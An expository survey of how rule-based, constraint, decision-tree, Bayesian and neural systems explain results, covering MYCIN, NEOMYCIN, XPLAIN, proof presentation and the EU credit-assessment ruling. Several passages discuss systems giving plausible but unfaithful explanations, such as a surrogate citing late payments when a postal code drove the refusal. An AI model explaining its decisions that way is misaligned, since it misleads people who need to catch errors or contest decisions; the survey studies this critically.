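# How rule-based, constraint, decision-tree, Bayesian and neural systems can explain their results to people, and where they cannot

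## What a person needs from an explanation

In artificial intelligence (AI), an explanation tells a person why a computer system reached a particular result. A doctor may want one to check a diagnosis before acting on it, an engineer to find a fault, and a customer to contest a refusal. Research on explanation goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that applied knowledge specialists had written down as rules. Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021), in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace how interest faded after the mid-1980s and came back with machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of using knowledge that people have written down.

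Most of these systems keep some record of their work, but that record supports the computation and is usually not what a person asking "why?" needs.

### Five kinds of system and their records

Rule-based systems hold knowledge as if-then rules ("if an applicant has two unpaid bills, the risk is high") and apply them to the facts of a case until they reach a conclusion. They include expert systems and automated theorem provers, which derive mathematical statements from axioms. They record a reasoning trace, which lists in order the steps the system took to reach the result and the facts that triggered each one.

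Constraint systems start with unknowns and conditions that any answer must meet, such as a school timetable in which no teacher may be in two rooms at once. They search through combinations and discard those that break a condition. They end with either a solution or a finding that none exists. If the program keeps a log, it also records which condition ruled out each discarded choice.

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of tests, starting with one test at the root and ending in a category. A program usually learns the tests from examples. The record for each case is a path, which consists of the tests applied and their outcomes.

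A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events. Arrows show which events depend on which, and each event has a table of probabilities. When someone enters evidence, such as a symptom, the program recalculates the probabilities of the other events. It records only the probabilities before and after this recalculation.

Neural networks pass numbers through layers of simple units, each of which combines its inputs using weights learned in training. The only record of the computation is the list of numbers, called an activation, that the network holds at each point.

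*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) warns against classing rule-based, constraint and decision-tree systems as explainable and neural systems as not. It argues that a modern reasoning system hardly counts as explainable just because it works with symbols. A trace of forty thousand correct steps is symbolic, but few people could use it.

Helmut Horacek's 2017 paper *Requirements for Conceptual Representations of Explanations* examines how each of the five kinds of system could support explanations adequate for people, and which technical limits one has to accept. Its opening example is the Go program that had recently beaten a human champion, using neural networks, search and data from millions of games. A strong player would explain a move in terms of a weak group of stones, or territory. The program could not explain its play this way because it had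 no explicit representation of most of the concepts that players use. Researchers have since found human concepts encoded implicitly in the activations of a game-playing network, but they had to specify the concepts before searching for them.

### What people ask

Horacek sorted explanations into five categories, according to what the person is after. Suppose that an automated credit check turns down an application for a mobile phone contract. The categories then look like this:

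- Line of reasoning. The explanation sets out the chain of inferences, or its essential parts, so that someone can verify it: "Two unpaid bills make the applicant a late payer, and late payers without a fixed income count as high risk."
- Hypothetical inquiry. The person expected or preferred another outcome and asks what stood in its way: "Would the application have gone through with a deposit?"
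- Justification of a categorization. The answer gives the main factors behind a label: "The unpaid bills put this applicant in the high-risk class."
- Decision preference. The answer compares the result with its closest competitors: "The prepaid card came out ahead of the monthly plan because it carries no credit."
- Calculation. The answer covers the effect of quantities, preferably as simple ranges and with a word on where they come from: "Late payments cost between 40 and 60 points, going by last year's defaults."

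Horacek deliberately left out explanations of a system's overall strategy, such as why it tried one line of attack before another. They would be useful, but virtually no system had an explicit representation of how it worked. Čyras and colleagues instead separate explanations that answer "what" and "why" from those that answer "why not" and "what if", and both from those that answer "how". A person asking "how" wants to know how to change the system to get a better outcome from the same information. Such explanations were still uncommon in the reasoning systems they surveyed. Horacek's list has no category for them either, although they may be most of what an engineer repairing a system wants.

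Two of Horacek's five categories, the hypothetical inquiry and the decision preference, involve a comparison with something that did not happen. Research on how people explain things to one another suggests that such comparisons are much more widespread. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask contrastive questions, of the form "why P rather than Q?" instead of just "why P?" The event that happened is the fact, and the alternative the person had in mind is the foil, which often goes unspoken. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed", and then "because she was hot" is a good answer. If the questioner meant "rather than turn on the air conditioning", the same answer is useless, because the heat explains both actions equally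 well.

Miller's example of a program that sorts pictures of arthropods shows how the foil affects what an answer should contain. In his simplified scheme, a beetle has six legs, two eyes and two wings, a fly has six legs, five eyes and two wings, and a spider has eight legs, eight eyes and no wings. If someone asks why the program labeled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", it is enough to cite the eight legs. If the question is why it labeled a picture "fly" rather than "beetle", the answer has to cite the eyes, because both animals have six legs and two wings. Miller draws here on the philosopher Peter Lipton, who stated the general condition: to explain why P rather than Q, cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. An explainer who knows the foil can therefore leave out every cause that the two cases share, and need not even know them all.

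When a person asks "why P?" without stating the foil, the alternative they have in mind, the program must ask for it or guess. Reading the question as "why P rather than not-P?" does not solve this, because Lipton showed that a proper answer would have to list all the causes of P, which is more than people want. Miller also found that most AI work on contrastive questions missed their benefit, because it gave two complete explanations and left the person to find the difference.

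Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers whom Miller cites, hold that not every why-question implies a contrast. In their view, people ask some questions about plain facts out of curiosity, to see how something fits into the world, and the right answer is an unbroken causal story. Contrastive questions, they say, come up when something unexpected happens. The dispute matters less here because a refused applicant or a puzzled doctor is nearly always responding to something unexpected. A bigger reservation is that most of Miller's evidence concerns people explaining events and human behavior to other people. User studies by Lim and Dey provide some direct support from software. They found that "why not?" was a common question among users of programs that respond to their surroundings.

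The same literature shows that people expect to hear only a few causes. Miller cites an analysis of a story about a fatal car accident that found more than 20 events and 30 causes in just a few paragraphs. People explaining such an accident pick one or two. They tend to choose what was abnormal, what somebody did on purpose, and what separates the event from the foil, the alternative they are comparing it with. Faulty seals explain the loss of the Challenger space shuttle better than atmospheric oxygen does because oxygen is present at every launch, even though it was just as necessary and its presence was more certain.

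### What makes an answer adequate

Against this background Horacek's three criteria for an adequate explanation are easy to state, and harder to meet than they look.

Focus means an explanation contains what answers the question and little else. An applicant who asks about the deposit should hear about the deposit, not the other thirty data fields. When a system could not supply exactly the right content, Horacek preferred a partial answer to none.

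Vocabulary means the concepts an explanation uses, which the listener must already know or be able to learn. "Two unpaid bills" meets this requirement, but "component 17 exceeded 0.42" does not. Horacek was concerned with cases where a machine solves the problem in a fundamentally different way from people, so its approach may contain nothing that corresponds to the human concept. He did not mean the gap between expert and lay terms, which he believed language-generation software could bridge to some degree.

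Granularity is the size of the steps in an explanation. An explanation can be too coarse to be useful, such as "You failed the check", or too fine, such as a printout of every addition in the score. Horacek thinks too much detail first bores the reader and eventually makes the explanation incomprehensible.

He then matched each kind of system with its main weakness and a possible remedy:

| Kind of system | Weak point | Remedy |
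|---|---|---|
| Rules | Granularity | Transformations |
| Constraints | Content, in part | Extra searching |
| Decision trees | Vocabulary | Biasing the vocabulary |
| Bayesian networks | Role of numbers | Qualitative versions |
| Neural networks | Content, and more | Sensitivity analysis |

(The printed table has "Quantitative versions" for Bayesian networks. This must be a slip, because Horacek's text argues for qualitative descriptions.)

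The entry for rules is mostly about theorem provers, whose tiny formal steps have to be grouped into larger ones before a mathematician can follow them. Expert systems are easier to follow because people wrote their rules. Constraints are also usually stated in human terms, but the search discards a combination as soon as it finds one broken condition. That condition may not be the most informative one, or the only one, so a good answer to "why not Tuesday?" can require more searching just for the explanation. A decision tree gives a short, clear path, but the tests along it may not correspond to anything a person would recognize. Designers can address this by steering the learning program toward familiar concepts from the start, even if the tree comes out less compact.

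For Bayesian networks, Horacek proposed replacing exact probabilities with words such as "likely", and cited a study of automatically written arguments in which users preferred verbal descriptions to precise graphical displays. Miller's review suggests that this is not enough. People find statistical explanations unsatisfying unless they come with a cause. A student who asks why she got 50 percent on an exam will not be content to hear that most students got about 50 percent, or that such a mark was "quite likely". She may well find the dependencies in the network more useful than its probabilities, even when those are put into words.

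Horacek considered neural networks clearly the hardest of the five kinds of system to explain. People could understand only the input and the output, and he saw virtually nothing in between on which to base an explanation. The remaining option was to rerun the network on similar inputs and see which differences mattered, but he thought organizing a sensible set of reruns was itself an ambitious task.

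### Faithfulness

These remedies act on different things. Horacek's transformations rewrite a record that already exists. Biasing the vocabulary changes the system before it does any work, much as the Explainable Expert Systems project designed its programs for explanation from the start. Extra searching and sensitivity analysis produce new material after the result is in, which raises a problem that his three criteria do not cover. An extra search may find a condition that really is broken in the timetable, but that condition may not be the one that made the program drop Tuesday.

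A fourth criterion, faithfulness, is therefore necessary. A faithful explanation is true of the reasoning that produced the result, not merely plausible. When the explanation is a rule trace put into words, there is little risk of error apart from a bad translation. The risk grows when something other than the reasoning produces the explanation. Confalonieri and colleagues note that explanations of neural networks often take the form of a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Such a model, or a program trained to write reasons, might tell the phone customer that she was refused because of two late payments. That explanation is focused, familiar and short, but if the network actually reacted to her postal code, she could pay her bills on time for a year and be refused again.

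Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing software, argue that faithfulness must be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Training a text generator on explanations written by people makes its explanations plausible but does not guarantee that they are faithful. In one of their examples, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

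People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the system when it highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

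The social sciences are only a partial guide to how machines should explain their results. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be preferable to the true cause when the goal is to win a person's trust. People often explain things to each other this way, but if machines did so as a rule, their explanations would be worthless to anyone who wants to catch an error or contest a decision.

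Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests used to check whether an explanation reflects a model's actual reasoning. The first is that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so an imitation can be scored on how well it matches the original's decisions, a measure called fidelity. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs, so its explanations should change little when the input does. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, so deleting the parts an explanation marks as important should change the result. Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that any of these assumptions is true, and the first seems the weakest, since two pupils can give identical answers when one worked them out and the other memorised them. A poor score on these tests is a reason to doubt an explanation, but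 a good score does little to show that it is accurate.

They also think that perfect faithfulness is the wrong target. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some input. It is more practical to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. This seems right, though "enough" depends on what the person will do with the answer.

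### A legal yardstick

European law now has its own standard for explanations, which was not written for any particular kind of system. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what that phrase means. The court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports that an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment.

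The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. According to the court's digest of the case, neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of all the steps in the decision is concise and intelligible enough. Publishing a model's weights would therefore not satisfy the duty. Even a complete and accurate reasoning trace from a rule-based system can fall short.

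The court suggested that, at least for credit profiles, it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is what Horacek calls a hypothetical inquiry, and it is close to what he proposed for neural networks. A company cannot refuse to explain a result because its system is complex. If it claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

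The ruling does not use Horacek's terms, but its requirements closely match them. The information must be relevant, which corresponds to focus, and concise and intelligible, which covers granularity and vocabulary. The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, and the case shows why that is needed. According to the court in Vienna that referred the dispute, the information the customer received indicated very good credit standing, although the assessment actually used had rated her as not creditworthy.

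One way to meet such a standard is to change the system. In March 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, replaced a score that drew on about 250 data attributes with one based on 12 criteria. Consumers can now add up their points themselves, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. This applies Horacek's remedy for decision trees to a whole business. In October, German judges rejected the bureau's general appeal to trade secrecy and held that it must explain how it weighs each type of data (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). The bureau can show this directly with a 12-row points table. A neural network generally has no fixed weight for a type of data, because the effect of one input depends on all the others.

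## Rule-based systems: from the record of fired rules to reasons

A rule-based program starts close to this standard because people wrote its rules and it can list the ones it used. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics, set the pattern for explaining such programs. Its explanations began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's developers, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE. When the program asked a question, the command displayed the rule behind it in code. The group then realized that the same rule in English would give a doctor part of the reason for the question. Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

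### Up and down the tree of goals

MYCIN works backward from a goal. To identify an organism, it looks up the rules that draw conclusions about identity and tries them. If it cannot yet settle one of a rule's conditions, settling that condition becomes a subgoal, and the program looks for rules about it or asks the doctor. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues call the record of this process a history tree. For each goal, the tree contains the question asked or the rules tried, along with the condition that made each failed rule fail.

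Three rules from one of their sample consultations, slightly simplified, show how the commands use this record:

- Rule 27 draws conclusions about an organism's response to oxygen. In this case it gave 0.8 to "facultative" (able to grow with or without oxygen) and 0.2 to "anaerobic" (unable to grow with oxygen).
- Rule 37: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of laboratory staining), rod-shaped and facultative, and the patient did not catch the infection in a hospital, then it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae (0.8).
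- Rule 3: if the blood culture came from a sterile source, and a member of the organism's family matches it in its response to oxygen, then that member is the organism (0.9).

The numbers are certainty factors. Each expresses how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

At question 15 the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in a hospital, and the doctor can type WHY instead of answering. The program moves one step up the tree, where Rule 37 connects the question to the goal of finding the organism's family. It prints that goal and the rule, separating the three conditions it has established from the one it has not. If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up to Rule 3 and the goal of finding the organism's identity.

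HOW moves down through the rules. If the doctor asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, it prints the two conclusions of Rule 27 with their certainties. If the doctor asks how it established the staining result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question, because that result came from the doctor's answer rather than from a rule.

MYCIN produced its English from templates. Its developers wrote all the rules using about 60 building blocks and gave each block a phrase with blanks to fill in, so a new rule needed no new text. The program printed the same rules that it ran, so a change to a rule also changed the printed text.

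The program can also use the tree to answer some negative questions. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and printed the condition that failed, which was that the organism be round. In reply to a further question, it explained that the organism was definitely rod-shaped. This comes close to the contrastive answer that Miller recommends, since it cites a feature that distinguishes the organism from streptococcus. The method works less well when many rules could have applied. When another user asked why the program had not needed to know whether the organism was a contaminant, it listed six rules, reported that none had succeeded, and left the user to ask about each one by number.

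Davis developed these facilities in a program called TEIRESIAS. *Explanation* (1980), a draft chapter on the program, ranks accuracy above ease of understanding and describes the temptation to "dress things up just a bit". For example, the first eight or nine questions of a consultation came from a start-up routine that did not work like the rest of the program. If a doctor typed WHY at that point, TEIRESIAS showed the actual steps, even when they made little sense to anyone but a programmer.

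### Leaving steps out

A full trace soon becomes too long to read, so designers tried several ways of shortening it. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) reviews the main ones. Davis used the certainty factor as a rough measure of how informative a rule would be to the user. He assumed that near-certain rules, such as definitions, were common knowledge, and let the user set a threshold for the amount of detail. A program called BLAH instead cut the tree off at a chosen depth. In the MYCIN example, a limit of one level would leave Rule 3 and the bare statement that the organism belongs to Enterobacteriaceae.

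Both measures are crude. A definition may be perfectly certain but new to a student, and the most important step may lie deep in the tree. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) argued that a system has to fit its explanations to the user. In their approach, someone rates the concepts for complexity and importance, and the program selects steps to suit the user's experience and the detail requested. This is closer to how a teacher explains things, but the ratings are extra knowledge that the program does not need for its diagnosis.

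Deleting steps works for MYCIN because each of its rules already corresponds to a single thought that a doctor might have, unlike a step in a formal proof.

### What the trace lacks

William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group, tried to use the same rules to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON. He expected to apply the existing explanations fairly easily, but was surprised by how little they helped students.

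Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under eight years old. A student who asks for the reason can get only the rule. The medical reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule includes none of this, and MYCIN chose drugs just as well without it. A person who knows the reason, however, also knows when to break the rule. Stained teeth may be acceptable if the infection could kill the child and tetracycline would not.

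Clancey found that the experts often did not have this reasoning in mind for the programmers to write down. Physicians believed their rules, which worked, and had come to follow them by habit. When he and his colleagues asked them to justify the rules, many could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken.

The trace lists a rule's conditions without showing why they are in that order or what purpose each serves. MYCIN's rule about alcoholism has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Their order makes no logical difference, but the program checks them in sequence, so it establishes that the patient has meningitis before it asks whether the meningitis is bacterial, which is a sensible progression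 from the general to the specific. The age condition is there to keep the program from asking whether a child drinks.

MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only when people had entered the rules. As a result, some of its questions came in an order that had no medical reason. If a doctor wanted to know why the program asked about alcohol before steroids, the faithful answer could be just that rule 535 comes before rule 543.

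Even the certainty factors hide reasons. Clancey notes that in rules about causes, they generally combine how likely a diagnosis is with how much it would matter to miss it when choosing a treatment. A reader cannot tell from a value such as 0.3 how much each judgment contributed.

Clancey sorted the missing material into three kinds of knowledge, which the tetracycline rule can illustrate:

- Structural knowledge classifies findings and diagnoses. Blackened teeth are one of several undesirable changes to the body, along with nausea and diarrhea.
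- Strategic knowledge is the plan for deciding what to consider and when. Southwick's version for this rule is to consider side effects before prescribing a treatment.
- Support knowledge is the justification for the rule, here the effect of tetracycline on growing bones and teeth.

Support knowledge has no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to chemical bonding, which few users want to hear about. Clancey's answer was to stop at an idea the listener already has, such as that people dislike black teeth. A demonstration program applied this to MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis, relating each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which organisms enter the body, travel, multiply and cause symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible.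 Granularity and vocabulary are connected here, because the right size of step depends on which concepts the listener has.

### NEOMYCIN: writing the strategy down

Clancey's group rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which keeps its diagnostic strategy in separate rules, called metarules, that determine which medical knowledge to use next. One metarule is, in effect, "if the current hypothesis has unusual causes, pursue them". When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the organisms that the developers labeled as unusual causes. Because the metarule mentions no disease, it would also work for another disease with its own list of unusual causes.

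*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) contrasts MYCIN's explanations, which cite rules, with NEOMYCIN's, which describe the program's diagnostic strategy. When MYCIN asks whether a patient named Mary lives in crowded conditions and the user types WHY, it prints a rule that links crowding to one species of bacteria with a certainty of 0.2. When NEOMYCIN asks whether Mary has been in a hospital recently and the user types WHY, it answers that it is completing its picture of the patient by looking at her medical history, and that some general questions remain. A student could use the same plan with another patient. NEOMYCIN's developers wanted it to give both the general principle and its application to the case, because a strategy stated only through examples is hard to apply to new cases.

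Clancey reports that the repair took many hours of consultation about the purposes of MYCIN's rules and conditions with the people who originally wrote them. The repair was also incomplete. The metarules themselves have an order, and the developers had no theory to justify parts of it, so a user who asks why one strategy comes first meets the same lack of reasons at the level of the metarules. NEOMYCIN also did not represent the support knowledge behind its medical rules.

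### XPLAIN: deriving the program from its reasons

William Swartout suggested that a computer could write the program and record why each part is there, since those reasons get lost when a person writes it.

Swartout's test case was an existing program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too high. The program could translate its own code into English. For a patient with too much calcium in the blood, the translation described setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and adding the condition to a list of reasons. It did not mention that the excess calcium makes digitalis more dangerous. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* compares this to a recipe, which a cook can follow to bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

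In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the old digitalis program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. They asked how the program calculated something, why its advice was reasonable, and what its questions meant. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

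The new system, XPLAIN, was meant to answer such questions about reasons. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes how it derives a piece of the advisory program:

1. A domain model holds facts about causes. High calcium and low potassium each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis has the same effect, and the result can be ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.
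2. A domain principle holds a general method. To anticipate a drug's toxicity, look for any finding that contributes to a danger the drug also contributes to. If the patient has that finding, reduce the dose, and otherwise maintain it.
3. An automatic programmer, called the Writer, compares the principle with the model. It finds two matches, calcium and potassium, and creates a check for each.
4. The Writer breaks these checks down into smaller goals until it reaches basic operations such as addition. It saves every step, including the facts that matched, in a tree with "administer digitalis" at the top.

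When the finished program prompts the doctor for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN traces the question back through this tree. It prints the goal (anticipating toxicity), the causal facts that matched, and the resulting advice to reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks the same about the prompt for the calcium level, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium.

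There is good reason to think this justification is faithful, because it cites the causal facts that the Writer used to produce the check. If someone removed the link between calcium and the heart's rhythm from the model and ran the Writer again, both the check for calcium and its explanation would disappear. When a programmer adds explanatory text to finished code, nothing ensures that the text matches what the code does.

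XPLAIN takes its facts and principles as given, so it cannot justify them. It also prompts the developer for any numerical constants it needs, so it can explain why it reduces the dose for high calcium but not the size of the reduction. Nor does it handle questions about what terms mean, such as a student's question about whether "stable" kidney function could be stable but abnormal.

The main drawback is the work of writing the system. Swartout first planned to build the records by hand because he thought automatic programming too difficult. He later conjectured that once a system represents enough knowledge to explain a program properly, generating the program is not much harder. Digitalis was a favorable case because the causes were in textbooks and the general method was compact. XPLAIN reproduced major portions of the old advisor, but much of what experts know in other fields may be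 harder to express as causes and general methods.

Its successor, the Explainable Expert Systems project, still generated the program and recorded the derivation, but also represented definitions of terms and trade-offs between methods. Johanna Moore, who worked on the project, added a way to handle follow-up questions. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe her method as a conversation in which the program plans an explanation to meet a particular goal, keeps track of what it has told the user, and tries again if the user is not satisfied. MYCIN had no such memory, although its developers found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what had gone before.

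### A separate line of explanation

Michael Wick and William Thompson questioned whether an explanation should follow the program's reasoning at all. People explaining how they solved a problem leave out steps and sometimes add arguments they did not use at the time. In Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, explanation is therefore a separate task with its own knowledge. As Lacave and Díez describe it, the expert system passes on clues about its reasoning, a filter selects some of them, and another component uses the explanation knowledge to build a justification around those clues.

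This can produce a much better account than a trace, because the expert system can use whatever shortcuts solve the problem while the explanation follows the order and concepts of a textbook. But the explanation is less faithful to how the system reached its result. If a faulty rule happened to produce a reasonable diagnosis, REX could support the diagnosis with sound medicine and hide the fault, which could then lead to a wrong diagnosis for a later patient.

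Clancey describes how medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by picturing "bacteria eating glucose". Research has discredited that account, but it still helps students remember the rule. A false explanation like this may be good enough for teaching, but it is not good enough for checking a decision.

Support knowledge has the same difficulty. Suppose someone adds a note about blackened teeth to MYCIN's tetracycline rule. The note is medically correct and explains why the advice is good, but it doesn't explain what made the program give that advice, because MYCIN would do the same if the note were wrong. To avoid misleading readers, a system could present both explanations and label them, so that readers know which one to use when looking for a fault.

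### Which kind users accept

In 1995, Ye and Johnson published an experiment that compared three kinds of explanation: a trace of the system's reasoning, a justification of that reasoning, and an account of the system's strategy. Twenty practicing auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system that offered all three. Darlington reports, in a 2008 paper on healthcare expert systems, that justification was the most effective at improving users' attitudes toward the system.

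This supports Clancey and Swartout's view that the missing reasons matter to users. However, the study was small and covered only one profession. Acceptance also shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the system's reasoning, so a method like REX's could unintentionally lead users to accept bad advice.

Experts and non-experts also want different things from explanations. Darlington cites later studies in which experts tended to prefer traces shown after the result, and used explanations to resolve disagreements and check alternatives. Non-experts made more use of justifications and definitions, often to learn. This makes sense because an expert can supply the medical reason for a rule but needs a trace to see what the program did, while a novice may be unable to judge the rule without a justification.

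### Current rule languages

Rule systems in use today mainly improve on the trace. Programs in Datalog, a rule language for querying databases and analyzing software, can derive millions of facts, too many to store a full explanation for each. Soufflé, a widely used implementation, can instead save a rule number and the height of the proof with each fact, then rebuild the proof when a programmer asks for it.

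Answer-set programs add rules with exceptions, such as "a bird can fly unless there is evidence that it is abnormal". A conclusion from such a rule depends partly on finding no evidence of an exception, so a complete explanation has to include the failed attempts to establish one, much as MYCIN did when it ruled out streptococcus. One answer-set system, s(CASP), prints a tree that includes these failures. It also lets the programmer attach an English pattern to each type of statement, which is essentially MYCIN's template method.

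An ontology defines the concepts of a field and the relations among them. Protégé, a common ontology editor, can explain a conclusion by showing a set of statements from which it follows. This keeps the explanation focused, because every statement in the set is needed for the argument. Researchers call such a set a "justification", but it is closer to a trace than to what Swartout meant by the word, because it lists the statements that lead to the conclusion without giving grounds for believing them.

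None of these methods can recover a reason that nobody recorded. If the tetracycline rule were translated into any of the three languages, the resulting proof would not mention teeth. A language model could suggest a reason from general medical knowledge, and that reason might well be correct. But only the rule's author could confirm that it was the reason for including the rule in the program, and Clancey found that even the experts often could not say.

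## Automated proofs: from small formal steps to a readable argument

Automated theorem provers also apply rules and record each step. Apart from bugs, their traces are complete and correct, but the steps are much smaller than MYCIN's, and a mathematician would skip most of them. According to Horacek, provers worked almost entirely by a method called resolution, and in resolution proofs the connection to the original axioms and definitions largely disappears.

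### One inference, three proofs

Suppose F is a subset of G and x is in F. Then x is in G, because "F is a subset of G" means that everything in F is also in G.

A resolution prover cannot use this definition as it stands. It first rewrites every statement as clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must hold. The definition of "subset" turns into three clauses, which hold for any sets S and T and any y:

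- S is not a subset of T, or y is not in S, or y is in T.
- S is a subset of T, or w(S,T) is in S.
- S is a subset of T, or w(S,T) is not in T.

The program introduced the function w, which appears in no textbook definition of "subset". When S is not a subset of T, w(S,T) stands for an element of S that is not in T.

The prover then assumes the opposite of what it wants to prove and looks for a contradiction. It repeatedly takes two clauses, one of which contains a statement that the other denies, removes that statement from both, and joins what is left:

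1. x is not in G. (This is the opposite of the goal.)
2. S is not a subset of G, or x is not in S. (Line 1 and the first clause, with G for T and x for y.)
3. x is not in F. (Line 2 and the given fact that F is a subset of G.)
4. Contradiction. (Line 3 and the given fact that x is in F.)

Every line is correct, but the argument works backward from a false assumption and never defines "subset". In a proof with thousands of such lines, few readers could tell which definition a clause came from.

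Natural deduction, a system that logicians designed to resemble ordinary argument, works forward:

1. For any sets S and T, S is a subset of T exactly when everything in S is in T. (Definition.)
2. F is a subset of G exactly when everything in F is in G. (Line 1, applied to F and G.)
3. If F is a subset of G, then everything in F is in G. (One half of line 2.)
4. Everything in F is in G. (Line 3 and the first given fact.)
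5. If x is in F, then x is in G. (Line 4, applied to x.)
6. x is in G. (Line 5 and the second given fact.)

Anyone can follow this, but it is tedious. A textbook would just have "x is in F, and therefore in G by the definition of subset".

### Lifting a proof to the assertion level

Xiaorong Huang called this third version the assertion level, because each step applies one assertion, such as a definition or a theorem. In 1994 he described how a program can produce this version from a natural deduction proof, which other software can construct from a resolution proof. The program looks for groups of steps that together apply a single assertion, and replaces each group with one step that names the assertion. In the example, lines 2 to 6 become one step. The shortening is safe because the program can always expand the step again.

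Horacek found that this makes the steps too large for some patterns of inference, especially when one step combines several of them, and he advised breaking these steps back down. One such pattern is modus tollens, which goes from "if A, then B" and "not B" to "not A". Suppose that F is a subset of G but x is not in G. The one-step version is "x is not in F, by the definition of subset", and the reader has to work backwards from the definition to see why. It is easier to read "If x were in F, it would also be in G. It is not in G, so it is not in F." The other pattern is disjunction elimination, or proof by cases. If x is in F or in H, and both are subsets of G, then x is in G, but most readers would rather see the two cases separately.

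Even after these adjustments, the result is a full proof. Mathematicians often explain a proof with a sketch, which gives the main stages, or with its idea, the move that makes the argument work. In 2017, Horacek described both as essentially unexplored. He thought the skeleton of a proof plan might serve as a sketch, but few researchers had tried it. Huang's method cannot produce a sketch, because it groups steps that use the same assertion and does not measure which steps matter. If it cut a million-step proof to a tenth of its length, 100,000 steps would remain.

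### Certificates that only a program can read

Some automated proofs contain almost no readable argument to extract from the formal steps. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical clauses, to study whether the numbers from 1 upward can be colored red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one color. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². Such a coloring is possible for the numbers 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825.

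Anyone can check a coloring of the first 7,824 numbers by going through the triples. To show that no coloring works for 7,825, the solver produced a certificate of about 200 terabytes. A certificate is a record that a second, much simpler program can check, so nobody has to trust the solver. Here the second program tests that each new clause follows from the earlier ones.

The certificate settles the question but doesn't show why the limit is 7,825. The problem uses hardly any concepts beyond the triples themselves, so the proof consists of a vast number of cases, and there may be no shorter explanation.

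Such a gap can last a long time. In 1976, mathematicians used a computer to go through many cases and prove that four colors are enough for any flat map. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks a conceptually clear proof is still missing, according to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a summary of interviews with mathematicians.

### Proofs in Lean

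AI systems now write proofs in large numbers, usually in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. Because the kernel could have bugs, people also run independently written checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 of these checkers in one public collection.

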